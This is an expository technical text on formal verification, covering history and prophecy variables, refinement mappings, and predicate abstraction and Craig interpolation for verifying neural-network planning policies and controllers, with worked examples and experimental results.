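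In *On the Strength of Owicki-Gries for Resources*, Malkis and Mauborgne (2011) worked out what the method can prove without added variables. Every program has a unique smallest proof of this kind, found by starting from the initial values and adding whatever the program's steps force until nothing changes. One of their examples is a file that many readers but only one writer may use at once. A shared variable aw counts the active writers. The smallest proof shows that aw never exceeds 1, but it still allows states in which two writers are writing, because it doesn't relate each writer's position to the count. A flag for each writer, with the condition that aw equals the sum of the flags, could supply that relation. The method is complete with added variables, but Malkis and Mauborgne note that people had so far introduced them only by hand.

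### Recording the past and predicting the future

The counters y and z and the remembered gap p are history variables. A safety proof that can use the complete state and any logic doesn't need history variables, because the set of reachable states is always an invariant. They matter when the proof's vocabulary or logic is restricted, or when the proof compares two descriptions of a system that have different hidden variables.

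Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, whose journal version appeared in 1991, studied such comparisons. A detailed description S1 implements a more abstract description S2 if S2 allows every visible behaviour of S1. The convenient way to prove this is a refinement mapping, a function that turns each state of S1 into a state of S2. It must keep the visible part unchanged, send initial states to initial states, and send each step of S1 to a step of S2 or to no change at all. One then reasons about single steps instead of whole runs. (For requirements that something eventually happens, there is a further condition on whole runs.)

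Sometimes S1 implements S2 even though no mapping exists. Suppose S2 is a three-bit clock that displays only its lowest bit, while S1 alternates between 0 and 1. Their visible behavior is the same, but the lowest bit doesn't determine the other two. Adding a history variable to S1 that counts past steps supplies the missing bits.

In a second example, both systems display ten arbitrary numbers one at a time. S1 picks each number as it displays it, while S2 picks all ten before displaying any. A mapping would have to turn the current state of S1 into a list that includes numbers S1 hasn't picked yet, and no record of the past contains those. A prophecy variable adds a guess at those numbers to the state, and S1 may then pick only numbers that match the guess. Since every guess is possible at the start, every original run of S1 is still possible with the guess that matches it.

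A prediction may rule out something the real system can do. Abadi and Lamport's rules therefore require that, for every real step and every prediction held after it, some prediction held before the step leads to that later one. The rules also require each real state to have at least one possible prediction and only finitely many. To show why the number must be finite, Abadi and Lamport take a system that counts upwards and may stop at any time, and add a variable that predicts how many steps remain. If the count must stop by 9, the variable can be added safely. With no upper limit, the variable rules out the run that counts forever, because every prediction is a finite number.

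Their completeness theorem states that if S1 implements S2, then adding first a history variable and then a prophecy variable to S1 always makes a refinement mapping possible, under three conditions:

1. S1 is machine closed. Any extra requirement on it, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", excludes no finite run that its steps allow.
2. S2 has finite invisible nondeterminism. After finitely many visible steps, there are only finitely many possibilities for what its hidden part has done.
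3. S2 is internally continuous. If S2 forbids a complete run, one can tell this from the run's visible part together with some finite portion of the whole.

Any safety property can be described in a way that meets the conditions on S2, so the theorem applies to safety properties whenever people write the descriptions in a suitable form. Lamport recalls that *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* came about after he had a hunch that history and prophecy variables were all one needed. Abadi returned a few weeks later with a proof and conditions that Lamport had not suspected.

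The variables that the theorem provides may be inconvenient to use. For example, the history variable in its proof stores the entire run so far. Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, say they were never able to define the original kind of prophecy variable for a realistic example. Their newer kind predicts which of several actions will happen next. In one of their examples, a system reads a number and then either outputs an updated average or discards the number. The prophecy variable predicts "do" or "undo", and the mapping to a system that never discards anything treats a number marked "undo" as if it had not arrived.

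They also describe a completeness result that does not need the three conditions. It uses a constant that predicts the whole run at once. In their view, this puts "a state-based veneer over a behavioral proof" and makes the states impossibly complex for a model checker.

### Finding the extra variables automatically

*Counterexample-Guided Prophecy for Model Checking Modulo the Theory of Arrays* (Mann, Irfan and colleagues, 2021) automates the invention of such variables for systems with arrays. In its running example, every entry of an array starts at 0. Each step may write a number below 200 to one position, and it copies the entry at a chosen position i into an output. The property is that the output stays below 200. It is true but not inductive, because it doesn't constrain the array's contents. The obvious invariant, "every entry is below 200", needs a quantifier.

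Mann and colleagues add a history variable h, which holds the position read one step ago, and a prophecy variable p, which can start with any value and never changes. The new property is "if p = h, the output is below 200". If the original system ever output 200 or more, the new system would have a matching run in which p equals the position just read, and the new property would fail. So proving the new property proves the old one. The invariant is now "the entry at position p is below 200", together with the property itself. It needs no quantifier because p can be any position, so proving the inequality for p proves it for every position.

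The tool finds these variables by refinement. It first replaces the array with one that need not keep the values the system writes to it, then model-checks the result. If this produces a false alarm, the tool finds the array rule that the alarm violates and adds that rule for the positions involved. If a position comes from an earlier step, the tool adds a history variable and a prophecy variable to refer to it. The prototype outperformed the leading tools on most of the four benchmark sets.

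*Program Analysis with Prophecy and History Variables in the Nexis Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) uses both kinds of variable to prove that a compiler's optimisations are correct. Before moving or removing an assignment, the compiler must determine whether the program will read the variable later. A prophecy variable predicts this at each point in the program, while a history variable tracks which assignments the compiler has moved there. Nexis computes both by analysing the program's text. It also generates a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that the predictions do not block any step of the original program. Abadi and Lamport's rules guard against the same problem. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, wrote the Lean code under Rinard's supervision. The predictions are much easier to compute than predictions about an arbitrary future because they concern a finite list of variables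 in a known program.

### Replacing hidden state with the whole record

If the safety property concerns only observables, a complete record of past readings can always replace the hidden variables. Abadi and Lamport prove a general form of this. They build a machine whose internal state is the list of everything visible so far. It may add a reading only if some allowed behaviour begins with the extended list. For a real system, let the allowed behaviours be the sequences of readings that its runs can produce. The machine then produces the same finite lists of readings as the system, so it can reach an unsafe reading if and only if the system can. The machine has the invariant that its list is one the real system can produce, and this excludes unsafe readings if the system is safe.

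The drawback is that the formula grows with the list of readings. For k + 1 readings, the invariant states that hidden values h₀, …, hₖ exist that fit the readings and every step between them. Even if one can eliminate those hidden values, a separate condition remains for each list length, and runs can be arbitrarily long. The method becomes practical when a short summary can replace the list. For the car, one earlier reading is enough, but in other systems no fixed number of recent readings may be enough. Suppose a lamp shows red or green when someone switches it on, then white for any length of time, and then its first colour again. During the white phase, a fixed number of recent readings may not include the first colour, but one stored bit would record it. A controller's memory can serve as that bit.

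Philosophers of science have debated a similar replacement. On the simple account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), a theoretical term refers to something nobody can observe, such as an electron or a gene. In 1953 Craig proved a theorem, separate from his interpolation theorem, that shows how to eliminate such terms. If a program can list all the consequences of a theory, one can construct axioms that contain only observational terms and imply exactly the theory's observational consequences. The construction replaces the nth such consequence on the list with n copies of itself joined by "and". To check whether a formula is an axiom, one counts the copies and runs the listing program that far. Carl Hempel described the resulting dilemma in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*. If theoretical terms succeed in connecting observations, a law about observations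 alone could replace them, and if they fail, they are useless. Hempel replied that theories not only connect observations by deduction but also support inductive inferences and organise the facts economically, whereas Craig's construction generally yields an infinite list of axioms that gives no insight into why they hold.

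## Planning policies that see the whole state

The proof for the braking car needed a remembered reading because the car's instrument measured only the gap. Planning policies usually observe the whole state, which is a list of whole numbers, such as the position of every block on a table. The network reads the full list before each action, and a network without memory adds no state of its own. If such a policy is safe, there is always an invariant over the variables it reads. Finding one is hard because the network's choice of action can depend on those variables in complicated ways.

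In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) adapted predicate abstraction to this setting. They call their method policy predicate abstraction.

### A truck and a bridge

Suppose a truck must cross a bridge that can bear two packages. Its position x is 0 at the depot, 1 beside the bridge and 2 on the bridge. Its load p is between 0 and 5 packages. It has two actions:

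- *drive* adds 1 to x and is possible when x ≤ 1.
- *unload* subtracts 1 from p and is possible when p ≥ 1.

The truck starts at the depot with three or four packages. A state is unsafe if x = 2 and p ≥ 3. A tiny network gives each action a score, and the truck takes the action with the higher score. The network's two hidden neurons use the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), as do most networks that people have verified:

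score(unload) = ReLU(p − 2) − 3·ReLU(p − 4)
score(drive) = 0.5

Unloading scores 1 when the truck carries three packages, 2 when it carries four and 0 otherwise. The truck therefore unloads with three or four packages and drives otherwise. Driving with five would be a mistake, but no run starts with five packages and no action adds any, so the truck is safe.

The predicates x ≥ 2 and p ≥ 3 sort the states into groups. Ordinary predicate abstraction ignores the network, so it includes an arrow for driving onto the bridge with three packages, which the truck could do but the network never chooses. No choice of predicates can remove this path, because the system is unsafe without the network. Policy predicate abstraction draws an arrow from one group to another only if, in at least one state of the first group, the network chooses an action that leads to the second.

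The verifier uses an SMT solver to decide whether to draw an arrow. For example, the solver checks whether any whole numbers x and p satisfy x ≤ 1, p ≥ 3, x + 1 ≥ 2 and score(drive) > score(unload). Here, x = 1 and p = 5 do. Each check covers a single step, so it needs only one copy of the network. Bounded model checking needs a copy for every step, and Marzari and colleagues note that the worst-case time for exact solvers grows exponentially with the size of the network. On block-stacking tasks, the bounded model checker that Vinzent and colleagues wrote for comparison got through only four to six steps in 12 hours.

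Even with one copy, a general-purpose solver was usually too slow. The 2022 tool first lets the variables take fractional values so it can use Marabou, a solver built for ReLU networks. If there is no fractional solution, there is no whole-number one either. For the truck, Marabou might return p = 4.8. The tool would then try p ≤ 4, which has no solution, and p ≥ 5, which gives p = 5. This branching search finds the same arrows as the general-purpose solver.

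The neurons appear as variables inside each query but never in the predicates. A finished proof therefore describes the truck only by its position and load, even though the verifier used the network's weights to produce it. The 2023 survey *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* lists the need for the weights and for a formal model of the task among the method's limits.

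### Two causes of false alarms

In 2022, people still had to supply the predicates by hand. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023), Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated this step with counterexample-guided refinement. Their algorithm starts with no predicates and handles the truck as follows.

In round 1, all 18 states are in one group, which contains start states and unsafe states. No start state is unsafe, so the alarm is false. The algorithm adds the two parts of the unsafe condition, x ≥ 2 and p ≥ 3, as predicates.

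In round 2, the start states belong to the group x ≤ 1, p ≥ 3. An arrow for driving leads from this group to the unsafe one, because driving from the state x = 1, p = 5 leads there. But the real truck starts at x = 0, and one drive takes it only to x = 1. This false alarm comes from the transitions, and it would be false whatever the network chose.

To remove it, the algorithm computes a weakest precondition, the broadest condition before a step that guarantees a given condition after it. For an assignment, the algorithm just substitutes the assigned expression for the variable. Driving replaces x with x + 1, so x ≥ 2 holds afterwards exactly when x + 1 ≥ 2, or x ≥ 1, held before. On a longer path, the algorithm repeats the substitution for each earlier step and adds all the resulting conditions, so the abstraction can track the original condition along the whole path.

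*Round 3.* With x ≥ 1 added, the truck drives twice on the shortest path to an unsafe group. The truck could drive from x = 0 to x = 2 with three packages, so the algorithm runs the network on each state on the path. It finds that the network unloads in the first state. The arrow for driving exists only because the same group contains x = 0, p = 5, where the network does drive. This false alarm comes from the network's decisions. If the network had chosen every action on the path, the run would have been real and the policy unsafe.

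An ideal new predicate would describe the boundary between the states where the network drives and those where it unloads. Vinzent and colleagues leave that to future work and approximate the boundary with box constraints, which compare one variable with one number. They offer two ways to choose them:

- *Witness splitting* compares the state on the run, here p = 3, with the witness, the state that justified the arrow, here p = 5. For each variable on which they differ, it adds a condition that separates them. For the truck this is p < 5.
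- *Concretization exclusion* ignores the witness and separates the state on the run from all others. For each variable it adds one condition just below the current value and one just above. For the truck the only new condition is p ≥ 4.

*Round 4.* After witness splitting, the start states x = 0, p = 3 and x = 0, p = 4 form a separate group, where the network always unloads. It keeps unloading until two packages remain, then drives. No path leads to an unsafe group, so the proof is complete with four predicates. Concretization exclusion leaves p = 4 and p = 5 in the same group, which causes another false alarm, and it needs another round to separate them.

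If the network first leaves the path at a later step, the algorithm also uses weakest preconditions to carry the new condition back to the start.

The check in round 3 examines only one real run. Another run with the same actions might start in a different state and match the network's choices at every step. Ruling that out would require a query with one copy of the network for every step, which the method is designed to avoid. The algorithm instead refines the abstraction and searches again.

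### Why refinement stops

Every variable takes whole-number values in a bounded range, so there are finitely many states. Vinzent and colleagues prove that each refinement separates at least two states that were in the same group, so only finitely many refinements are possible. In the worst case, every state ends up in its own group, and the abstraction then has no false alarms.

The program that counted x and y up and down had no such guarantee because its numbers were unbounded. If they were bounded, refinement would also have to stop, but perhaps only after adding a predicate for almost every number. Similarly, the theorem guarantees an answer for planning policies, but not in reasonable time. Box constraints also fit some boundaries badly. If a network drives whenever one variable exceeds another, the boundary is diagonal, and boxes can only approximate it in small steps.

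Software verifiers often take new predicates from interpolants, which are derived from a solver's proof. Weakest preconditions need no such proof, and here they involve only the actions, not the network. Vinzent and colleagues point out that standard refinement tools are not built to handle "the network chooses to drive" as an ordinary precondition of driving, because that condition contains a case distinction for every neuron.

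### Twenty-seven policies

The 2023 experiment covered 27 trained networks, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Each run was limited to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. In Blocksworld, a policy moves four, six or eight blocks and must not leave too many on the table. In the 8-puzzle, it slides numbered tiles around a grid and must keep certain tiles off certain positions. In Transport, a truck must not cross a bridge while overloaded. Moves in the first two tasks can fail, which increases a cost counter for that block or tile, and the proof must cover every pattern of failures.

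Witness splitting gave these results:

| Task | Policies | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 18 | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| 8-puzzle | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transport | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 14 | 6 | 7 |

The fastest safety proof took under 9 seconds and the slowest 11.7 hours. Concretization exclusion was faster than witness splitting on 11 policies, mostly easy ones, but solved three fewer overall. Much of the speed came from searching first through groups whose predicates resemble the unsafe condition. Without this heuristic, witness splitting solved seven fewer policies.

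For comparison, Vinzent and colleagues translated the networks into the input language of nuXmv, a general model checker, and tried several of its algorithms. None of the algorithms proved any policy safe, but together they found all six unsafe policies. They found three of these policies faster than witness splitting did. The unsafe runs were only one to four steps long, so a search over a few steps was enough to find them. The comparison shows the value of a solver built for networks, but it provides little evidence about how other specialised methods would perform, because nuXmv was not designed for this task.

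The safety proofs used between 19 and 128 predicates. Vinzent and colleagues put the practical limit at around 80, and only the two 8-puzzle proofs exceeded it. Network size also affected difficulty. For four blocks and a policy that takes move costs into account, the proof needed 26 predicates and 370 seconds with 16 neurons per layer, but 29 predicates and almost seven hours with 64. Most of the extra time must have gone into queries about the larger network.

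Verification time also depends on the network's inputs. The corresponding 16-neuron policy that ignores move costs took less than 9 seconds to verify. The cost counters don't directly affect how many blocks are on the table, but if they are inputs to the network, its moves may depend on them, and the proof must account for that.

### The sweet spot

Adding predicates can make verification faster. In the 2022 experiments, Vinzent and colleagues gradually enlarged hand-made sets of box constraints and found that running time was lowest at intermediate sizes. When there are few predicates, each group covers a large region of network inputs, and queries about large regions are slow. But the number of groups grows exponentially as predicates are added.

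In two Blocksworld tasks, this best intermediate size was 40 and 56 percent of the full set of predicates. At exactly that size, the predicates described everything except the move costs and were enough to prove every start state safe. Racetrack, a task in which a car must not hit a wall, had no such intermediate size. The method proved nothing there until the predicates distinguished every state, and by then the abstraction no longer simplified anything. Simply listing all the states that the policy could reach took less than a second.

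Decision-induced alarms concern the network's decision, so identifying which variables influenced that decision might give better predicates. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tries this. The method starts at the witness and moves some of its variables part of the way towards their values in the state on the run. If no such move changes the network's choice, those variables are irrelevant, and the new predicates leave them out.

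For one policy with eight blocks, this cut the predicates added for network decisions from 27 to 11, on average over ten runs. But the total stayed at 62 because the algorithm added more predicates for transitions. The number of rounds also rose, from 36 to 52. Across 18 policies, no variant was clearly best. On more than half of them, choosing variables and split points at random took at most about ten times as long as the best method.

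Chance also strongly affected the results. Running times often varied by as much as their average, depending on which false alarm the search found first and which witness the solver returned. With different random seeds, the unchanged 2023 method proved one of the seven open policies safe.

### Safe because it is stuck

In the experiments described so far, a run ends if the network chooses an action that is impossible in the current state. For example, if a truck's network keeps choosing to unload after the last package is gone, the truck never crosses the bridge and therefore never crosses it overloaded.

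In practice, people usually take the action that the network scores highest among those that are possible. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, added this filter to the proof. They also ended each run at the goal, so that nothing afterward counts against the policy. With the filter, both of the 8-puzzle policies that the 2023 experiment had proved safe were unsafe. The earlier proofs were correct, but they applied to the unfiltered policies, which could get stuck before reaching an unsafe state.

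The filter makes each query harder. The network now chooses driving if driving scores higher than unloading *or* if unloading is impossible, and every alternative action adds another such "or". For one small Blocksworld policy, a direct encoding raised the time from 5 seconds to 8,550 seconds. Splitting the conditions into smaller parts and dropping those already settled within a group reduced it to 17 seconds. On larger Blocksworld tasks, the method still solved four fewer policies with the filter than without it.

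### When outcomes depend on chance

Assuming that any possible failure may happen at any time gives a worst-case guarantee. But if blocks sometimes slip, a policy may be unable to rule out an unsafe state, and it is more useful to know how likely one is. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to bound that probability over any number of steps. The bound covers the worst start state and the worst resolution of any uncertainty without assigned probabilities.

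A counterexample is now a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the permitted limit. Such a set can be a false alarm even when every path in it is real, because the paths may begin in different start states. Suppose the limit is 0.3, and the truck has one unsafe path of probability 0.2 when it starts with three packages and another of probability 0.2 when it starts with four. If both start states are in one group, the abstraction adds the two probabilities and gives a risk of 0.4, although neither start state has a risk above 0.2. Splitting the group, again with box constraints, removes the false alarm. Refinement still terminates because the number of states is finite.

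The experiments used versions of the same three tasks in which chance events threaten safety, such as blocks that drop onto the table at random. The tool computed lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unsafe state, and finished once the bounds were at most 0.05 apart. It finished on 16 of 32 instances. In ten of these, the worst-case probability was at least 0.95, so the result did not guarantee safety. The other six gave useful upper bounds. For example, the analysis of one four-block policy took 33 seconds and put the probability between 0.25 and 0.27.

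Three unfinished runs also produced upper bounds below 1. All nine such bounds are for Blocksworld, eight with four blocks and one with six. Ten runs on the 8-puzzle and Transport stopped after 12 hours or ran out of memory, and established only that the probability was between 0.1 and 1.

Computing the arrows took little longer with probabilities than without. Analysing the counterexamples was often the bottleneck, and on eight instances the tool had to collect more than 10,000 paths. Policies with the filter for possible actions were especially hard, and the tool did not finish on 9 of 13. Five established probabilistic model checkers did far worse. Four solved nothing, and the fifth solved only one six-block instance, taking more than twice as long as the new tool.

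### Training the network on groups

Decision-induced false alarms arise because a network can choose different actions in states that the abstraction groups together. Giving the network only the group as its input prevents this. Trainify, a tool from 2022, does so for control tasks with continuous variables. In one task, a car must climb out of a valley. An ordinary network would read the car's position and velocity. Trainify instead divides the range of possible positions and velocities into boxes and gives the network the lower and upper limits of both variables for the current box, four numbers in all. The network therefore chooses the same action for every state in a box.

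The verifier needs to run the network only once per box to find that action. It doesn't have to analyze the neurons, so a larger network does not make the proof harder. If the truck's network read only "at the depot, three or more packages", it could not unload with three packages and drive with five.

Transitions can still cause false alarms, because two states in the same box can lead to different boxes under the same action. When a check fails, Trainify splits the boxes involved and resumes training. It does not test whether the failure is a false alarm, so it may do this unnecessarily.

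On six standard control tasks, Trainify produced networks that satisfied all the specified properties and performed about as well as conventionally trained networks. In ten comparisons between the two, the Trainify networks' average reward was higher in four, equal in four and lower in two.

The approach also cannot certify a network already trained on exact readings. The boxes become part of the controller, which must look up the current box before every action and cannot respond to differences within it. The number of boxes multiplies with each added variable, so simple boxes suit tasks with only a few variables.

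## Interpolants inside a neural network and at its boundary

In the planning tasks, each solver query contained the whole network, although the predicates did not include any neurons. A network is also a formula, so one can cut it in two as one cuts a program run. The cut can be at the inputs, between two layers or at the output, and its position determines which variables the interpolant may contain.

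Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂

The output y is the distance between the inputs, so it never exceeds 1. To prove this by interpolation, we put the input ranges and everything before the cut in A, and the rest of the network and the claim y > 1 in B.

| Cut | Shared variables | An interpolant |
|---|---|---|
| At the inputs | x₁, x₂ | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 and x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1 |
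| At the hidden layer | h₁, h₂ | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 |
| At the output | y | y ≤ 1 |

Only the cut at the hidden layer splits the reasoning about the network between two sides, because each of the other cuts leaves the whole network on one side. Bounding the neurons separately isn't enough at this cut. The bounds h₁ ≤ 1 and h₂ ≤ 1 both hold, but they allow both neurons to equal 1, so they prove only y ≤ 2. They leave out the fact that the two neurons are never positive together.

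A solver can derive h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 by cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0, and adding x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0 with the Farkas rule gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1. If x₂ ≥ x₁, the same sum with the inputs swapped gives the same inequality. When A contains an "or", the interpolation rules join the results from each case with "or". Here the results are identical, so the interpolant is a single inequality. In a less symmetrical network they would differ, and the interpolant would have to keep both.

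### On and off patterns

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, look for interpolants that state only which neurons in a layer are on (positive) and which are off (zero). To guess these patterns, they run the network on many inputs, record which neurons are on in each layer, and train a decision tree to predict from this whether the output has the desired property. A solver then checks that every input in the region of interest produces the pattern and that the pattern guarantees the property.

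Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a network from a collision-avoidance system for drones, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. One property requires the network to advise no turn in a region where the other aircraft is far away. The solver Reluplex took 31 minutes to prove this directly. Using a pattern at the fifth layer, Reluplex took five minutes to prove that the pattern guarantees the advice and two to prove that inputs in the region produce the pattern. These seven minutes don't include learning the patterns, which took about 45 seconds per layer. The original pattern was too weak, and the proof succeeded only after they fixed the status of 48 neurons in the layer.

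For two harder properties, no single pattern covered the whole region. The best pattern covered 5,276 of 7,618 sampled inputs for one property and 256 of 441 for the other. Gopinath and colleagues therefore split the regions and checked the pieces in parallel. For the property on which Reluplex had timed out after 12 hours, the slowest of these checks took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

A pattern can be too coarse even when it covers every input. In the small network, "h₁ on, h₂ off" puts no limit on the size of h₁, so no pattern of this kind is an interpolant for y ≤ 1.

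### Backwards through the layers

A safety argument often starts from an output and asks which inputs lead to it, for example which readings make a controller steer left. The set of all such inputs is the output's preimage. Describing it exactly can take exponentially many linear pieces. In 2019, Dathathri, Gao and Murray, in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, approximated it with interpolants, as follows:

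1. Sample some inputs and keep those whose output is not the one of interest. Record the values that they produce at every layer.
2. Start at the last layer. Let A describe the values entering this layer that lead to the chosen output, and let B be the list of recorded values at the same point. Compute an interpolant.
3. Move back one layer. Let A describe the values that this layer maps into the previous interpolant, let B be the recorded values there, and compute the next interpolant.
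4. Repeat until the interpolant is a condition on the network's inputs.

Every input that leads to the chosen output satisfies the final condition. Other inputs may satisfy it too, but none of the kept samples does. Running the procedure for the opposite output and negating the resulting condition gives an inner approximation, a region where every input leads to the chosen output.

Suppose the output of interest in the small network is y ≥ 0.5, and one sample is x₁ = 0.3, x₂ = 0.2, which gives y = 0.1. At the hidden layer, h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0.5 is an interpolant. One layer back, the procedure can return "x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5 or x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0.5", which is the exact preimage. It could also return the same condition with 0.2 in place of 0.5, because that still excludes the sample. Samples closer to the boundary would rule out the looser condition. Dathathri and colleagues also use Albarghouthi and McMillan's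 search for simple interpolants.

Dathathri and colleagues work through one layer at a time to keep each query small. In their tests on networks that tell which quadrant a point lies in, running time rose almost linearly as they went from two to four hidden layers, but exponentially as they widened the layers from 5 to 20 neurons.

The main example is a cart that must keep a pole upright by pushing left or right. The network reads the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Computing the condition for each action took less than five minutes, and each condition is two linear inequalities joined by "or". A controller that used only the condition for "left" scored a perfect 200, as the network did.

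Dathathri and colleagues also used the conditions in place of the network in a proof about the cart. They showed that if all four readings are within 0.1 of zero, the pole's angular velocity is within 0.5 of zero one step later. The guarantee covers only that step. The solver assumed the condition for "left" when the cart moves left and the condition for "right" when it moves right, so the problem contained only observable variables and the action, with no neurons. Solving it took 0.124 seconds.

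This use of interpolation is now mainly of historical interest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, cite its exponential cost in the number of hidden neurons and use linear bounds instead. If the value z entering a neuron lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. In the small network this gives

h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2

Adding the two bounds cancels the inputs and leaves h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, the same interpolant as before but without any cases. In most networks such bounds are too loose at first. Zhang and colleagues then split the input region, either along an input or according to whether a chosen neuron is on, and compute new bounds for each part. Stopping at any time still gives a valid approximation.

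*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) made the method at least ten times faster on control tasks. It also extended the method to convolutional networks, which are often used for images and have far more neurons to split on.

### Inputs that share a classification

Interpolation is still used for a related task, explaining why a network put an input in a certain class. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) defines a space explanation of a class as a condition on the inputs that guarantees this class. The method starts with a sample that the network assigns to the class. Formula A sets the inputs equal to the sample's values. Formula B contains the network, the permitted input ranges and the claim that the network assigns the input to some other class. A and B contradict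 each other and share only the input variables, so any interpolant is a space explanation that covers the sample.

The rule for computing the interpolant determines how much more it covers. Suppose the small network classifies two inputs as "close" when y ≤ 0.5, and the sample is again x₁ = 0.3, x₂ = 0.2. The network is now in B, which has one case for x₁ ≥ x₂ and another for x₂ ≥ x₁. Adding A's inequalities gives x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.1 in one case and x₂ − x₁ ≤ −0.1 in the other, which together describe only the line x₁ − x₂ = 0.1. Adding B's inequalities instead and negating the result gives x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5 and x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0.5, which cover every pair classified as close. Labbaf and colleagues offer five rules of different strengths, including one halfway between these two.

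They tested three networks:

- One predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features, with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. An explanation took about 0.04 seconds.
- One sorts people into seven obesity levels from 15 features, with hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 neurons. An explanation took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds.
- One recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels, with one hidden layer of 200 neurons. An explanation took about 10 seconds.

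Earlier methods with formal guarantees treat features one at a time. An abductive explanation fixes some features at the sample's values and lets the others vary freely. An interval explanation gives each feature a range. For the "close" pairs, an interval explanation could be "both inputs are between 0 and 0.5", but no set of ranges can describe the diagonal band |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.5. On the heart-attack network, the averages were:

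| Explanation | Features not fixed at the sample's value | Inequalities | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Interval | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

The regions from interpolation usually neither contained the interval regions nor lay inside them. When interpolation started from an interval explanation instead of a sample, it always gave a larger region, taking 2.5 seconds on average.

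The drawback is readability, since a doctor would learn little from 51 inequalities over 13 features. Removing every inequality that the guarantee doesn't need reduced the average to 6.4, but took eight seconds. On the other two networks, this full reduction did not finish within the two-hour limit for each dataset. The rule that gives the largest regions produced formulas averaging 67,331 inequalities for the digits.

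Labbaf and colleagues also compared how well their tool and VeriX, a tool for abductive explanations, scale to larger problems. VeriX slowed sharply as images grew because it makes one query per pixel, while interpolation needs a single query. Adding layers slowed interpolation more than it slowed VeriX, probably because interpolation uses a general-purpose solver with no special techniques for neural networks.

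### The bridge between network and plant

All of these conditions describe the network alone. To prove a closed loop safe for unlimited time, a verifier must also show that each step preserves an invariant R. If s is the plant's state, f(s) the network's output and Env the plant's step, the requirement is:

R(s), a = f(s) and Env(s, a, s′) together imply R(s′)

Network solvers usually can't handle the plant's step, and SMT solvers can't handle a large network. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, therefore split the requirement in two with a condition that they call a bridge predicate:

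- R(s) and a = f(s) imply Bridge(s, a), which a network solver checks.
- Bridge(s, a) and Env(s, a, s′) imply R(s′), which an SMT solver checks.

A bridge is a Craig interpolant for a cut at the controller's interface. Let A be "R(s) and a = f(s)", and let B be "Env(s, a, s′) and not R(s′)". The neurons occur only in A and the next state only in B, so the shared variables are s and a. The bridge mentions only these variables, is implied by A, and contradicts B. If R is inductive, a bridge exists because A itself qualifies, but A contains the whole network, so using it as the bridge doesn't simplify the proof.

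The bridge has to record which output the network gives in which state. Zhou and Tripakis show this with a counter that should run from 0 to 3 and start again. The plant resets the counter s if the network's output a is at least 0, and otherwise adds 1. The network outputs −1 at 0, 1 and 2, and 1 at 3. The strongest condition on the outputs alone is "a is −1 or 1", which allows −1 at 3, and the counter then reaches 4. The bridge "s is 0, 1 or 2 and a = −1, or s = 3 and a = 1" rules this out.

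Zhou and Tripakis build such conditions by splitting the region R into smaller regions, rather than deriving them from a solver's proof. Their algorithm starts with all of R and computes a range that contains all the network's outputs there. If the SMT solver shows that every output in this range keeps the plant inside R, the algorithm adds the region and its range to the bridge. If the solver shows that every such output takes the plant out of R, R is not inductive and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, the algorithm halves the region along every dimension and repeats these steps on each part. It may never terminate, though it always did in the experiments.

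In the experiments, an object moves through a two-dimensional maze. The network takes the object's position (x, y) as input and outputs a movement (a, b), and the plant adds a tenth of the movement to the position. The object must stay where 0.22 ≤ x ≤ 0.98 and 0.54 ≤ y ≤ 0.98. The proposed invariant is a slightly smaller rectangle. In a noisy version, the plant may shrink each movement by up to half. Zhou and Tripakis trained nine networks for each version, with two layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons.

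The algorithm proved the invariant inductive for 17 of the 18 networks and refuted it for the other, taking at most 5.3 seconds each. The other network may still be safe, since a different invariant might work. When given the undivided requirement, the SMT solver took 40 to 52 seconds for the smallest networks and always exceeded the one-hour limit for those with 64 or more neurons per layer. Tools that compute reachable positions step by step were also fast on many of these mazes, but they covered only a fixed number of steps, such as 50.

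People still have to propose the invariant, and the plant's state is only the object's position. The method would have more trouble with many variables, because each additional one doubles the number of parts in a split.

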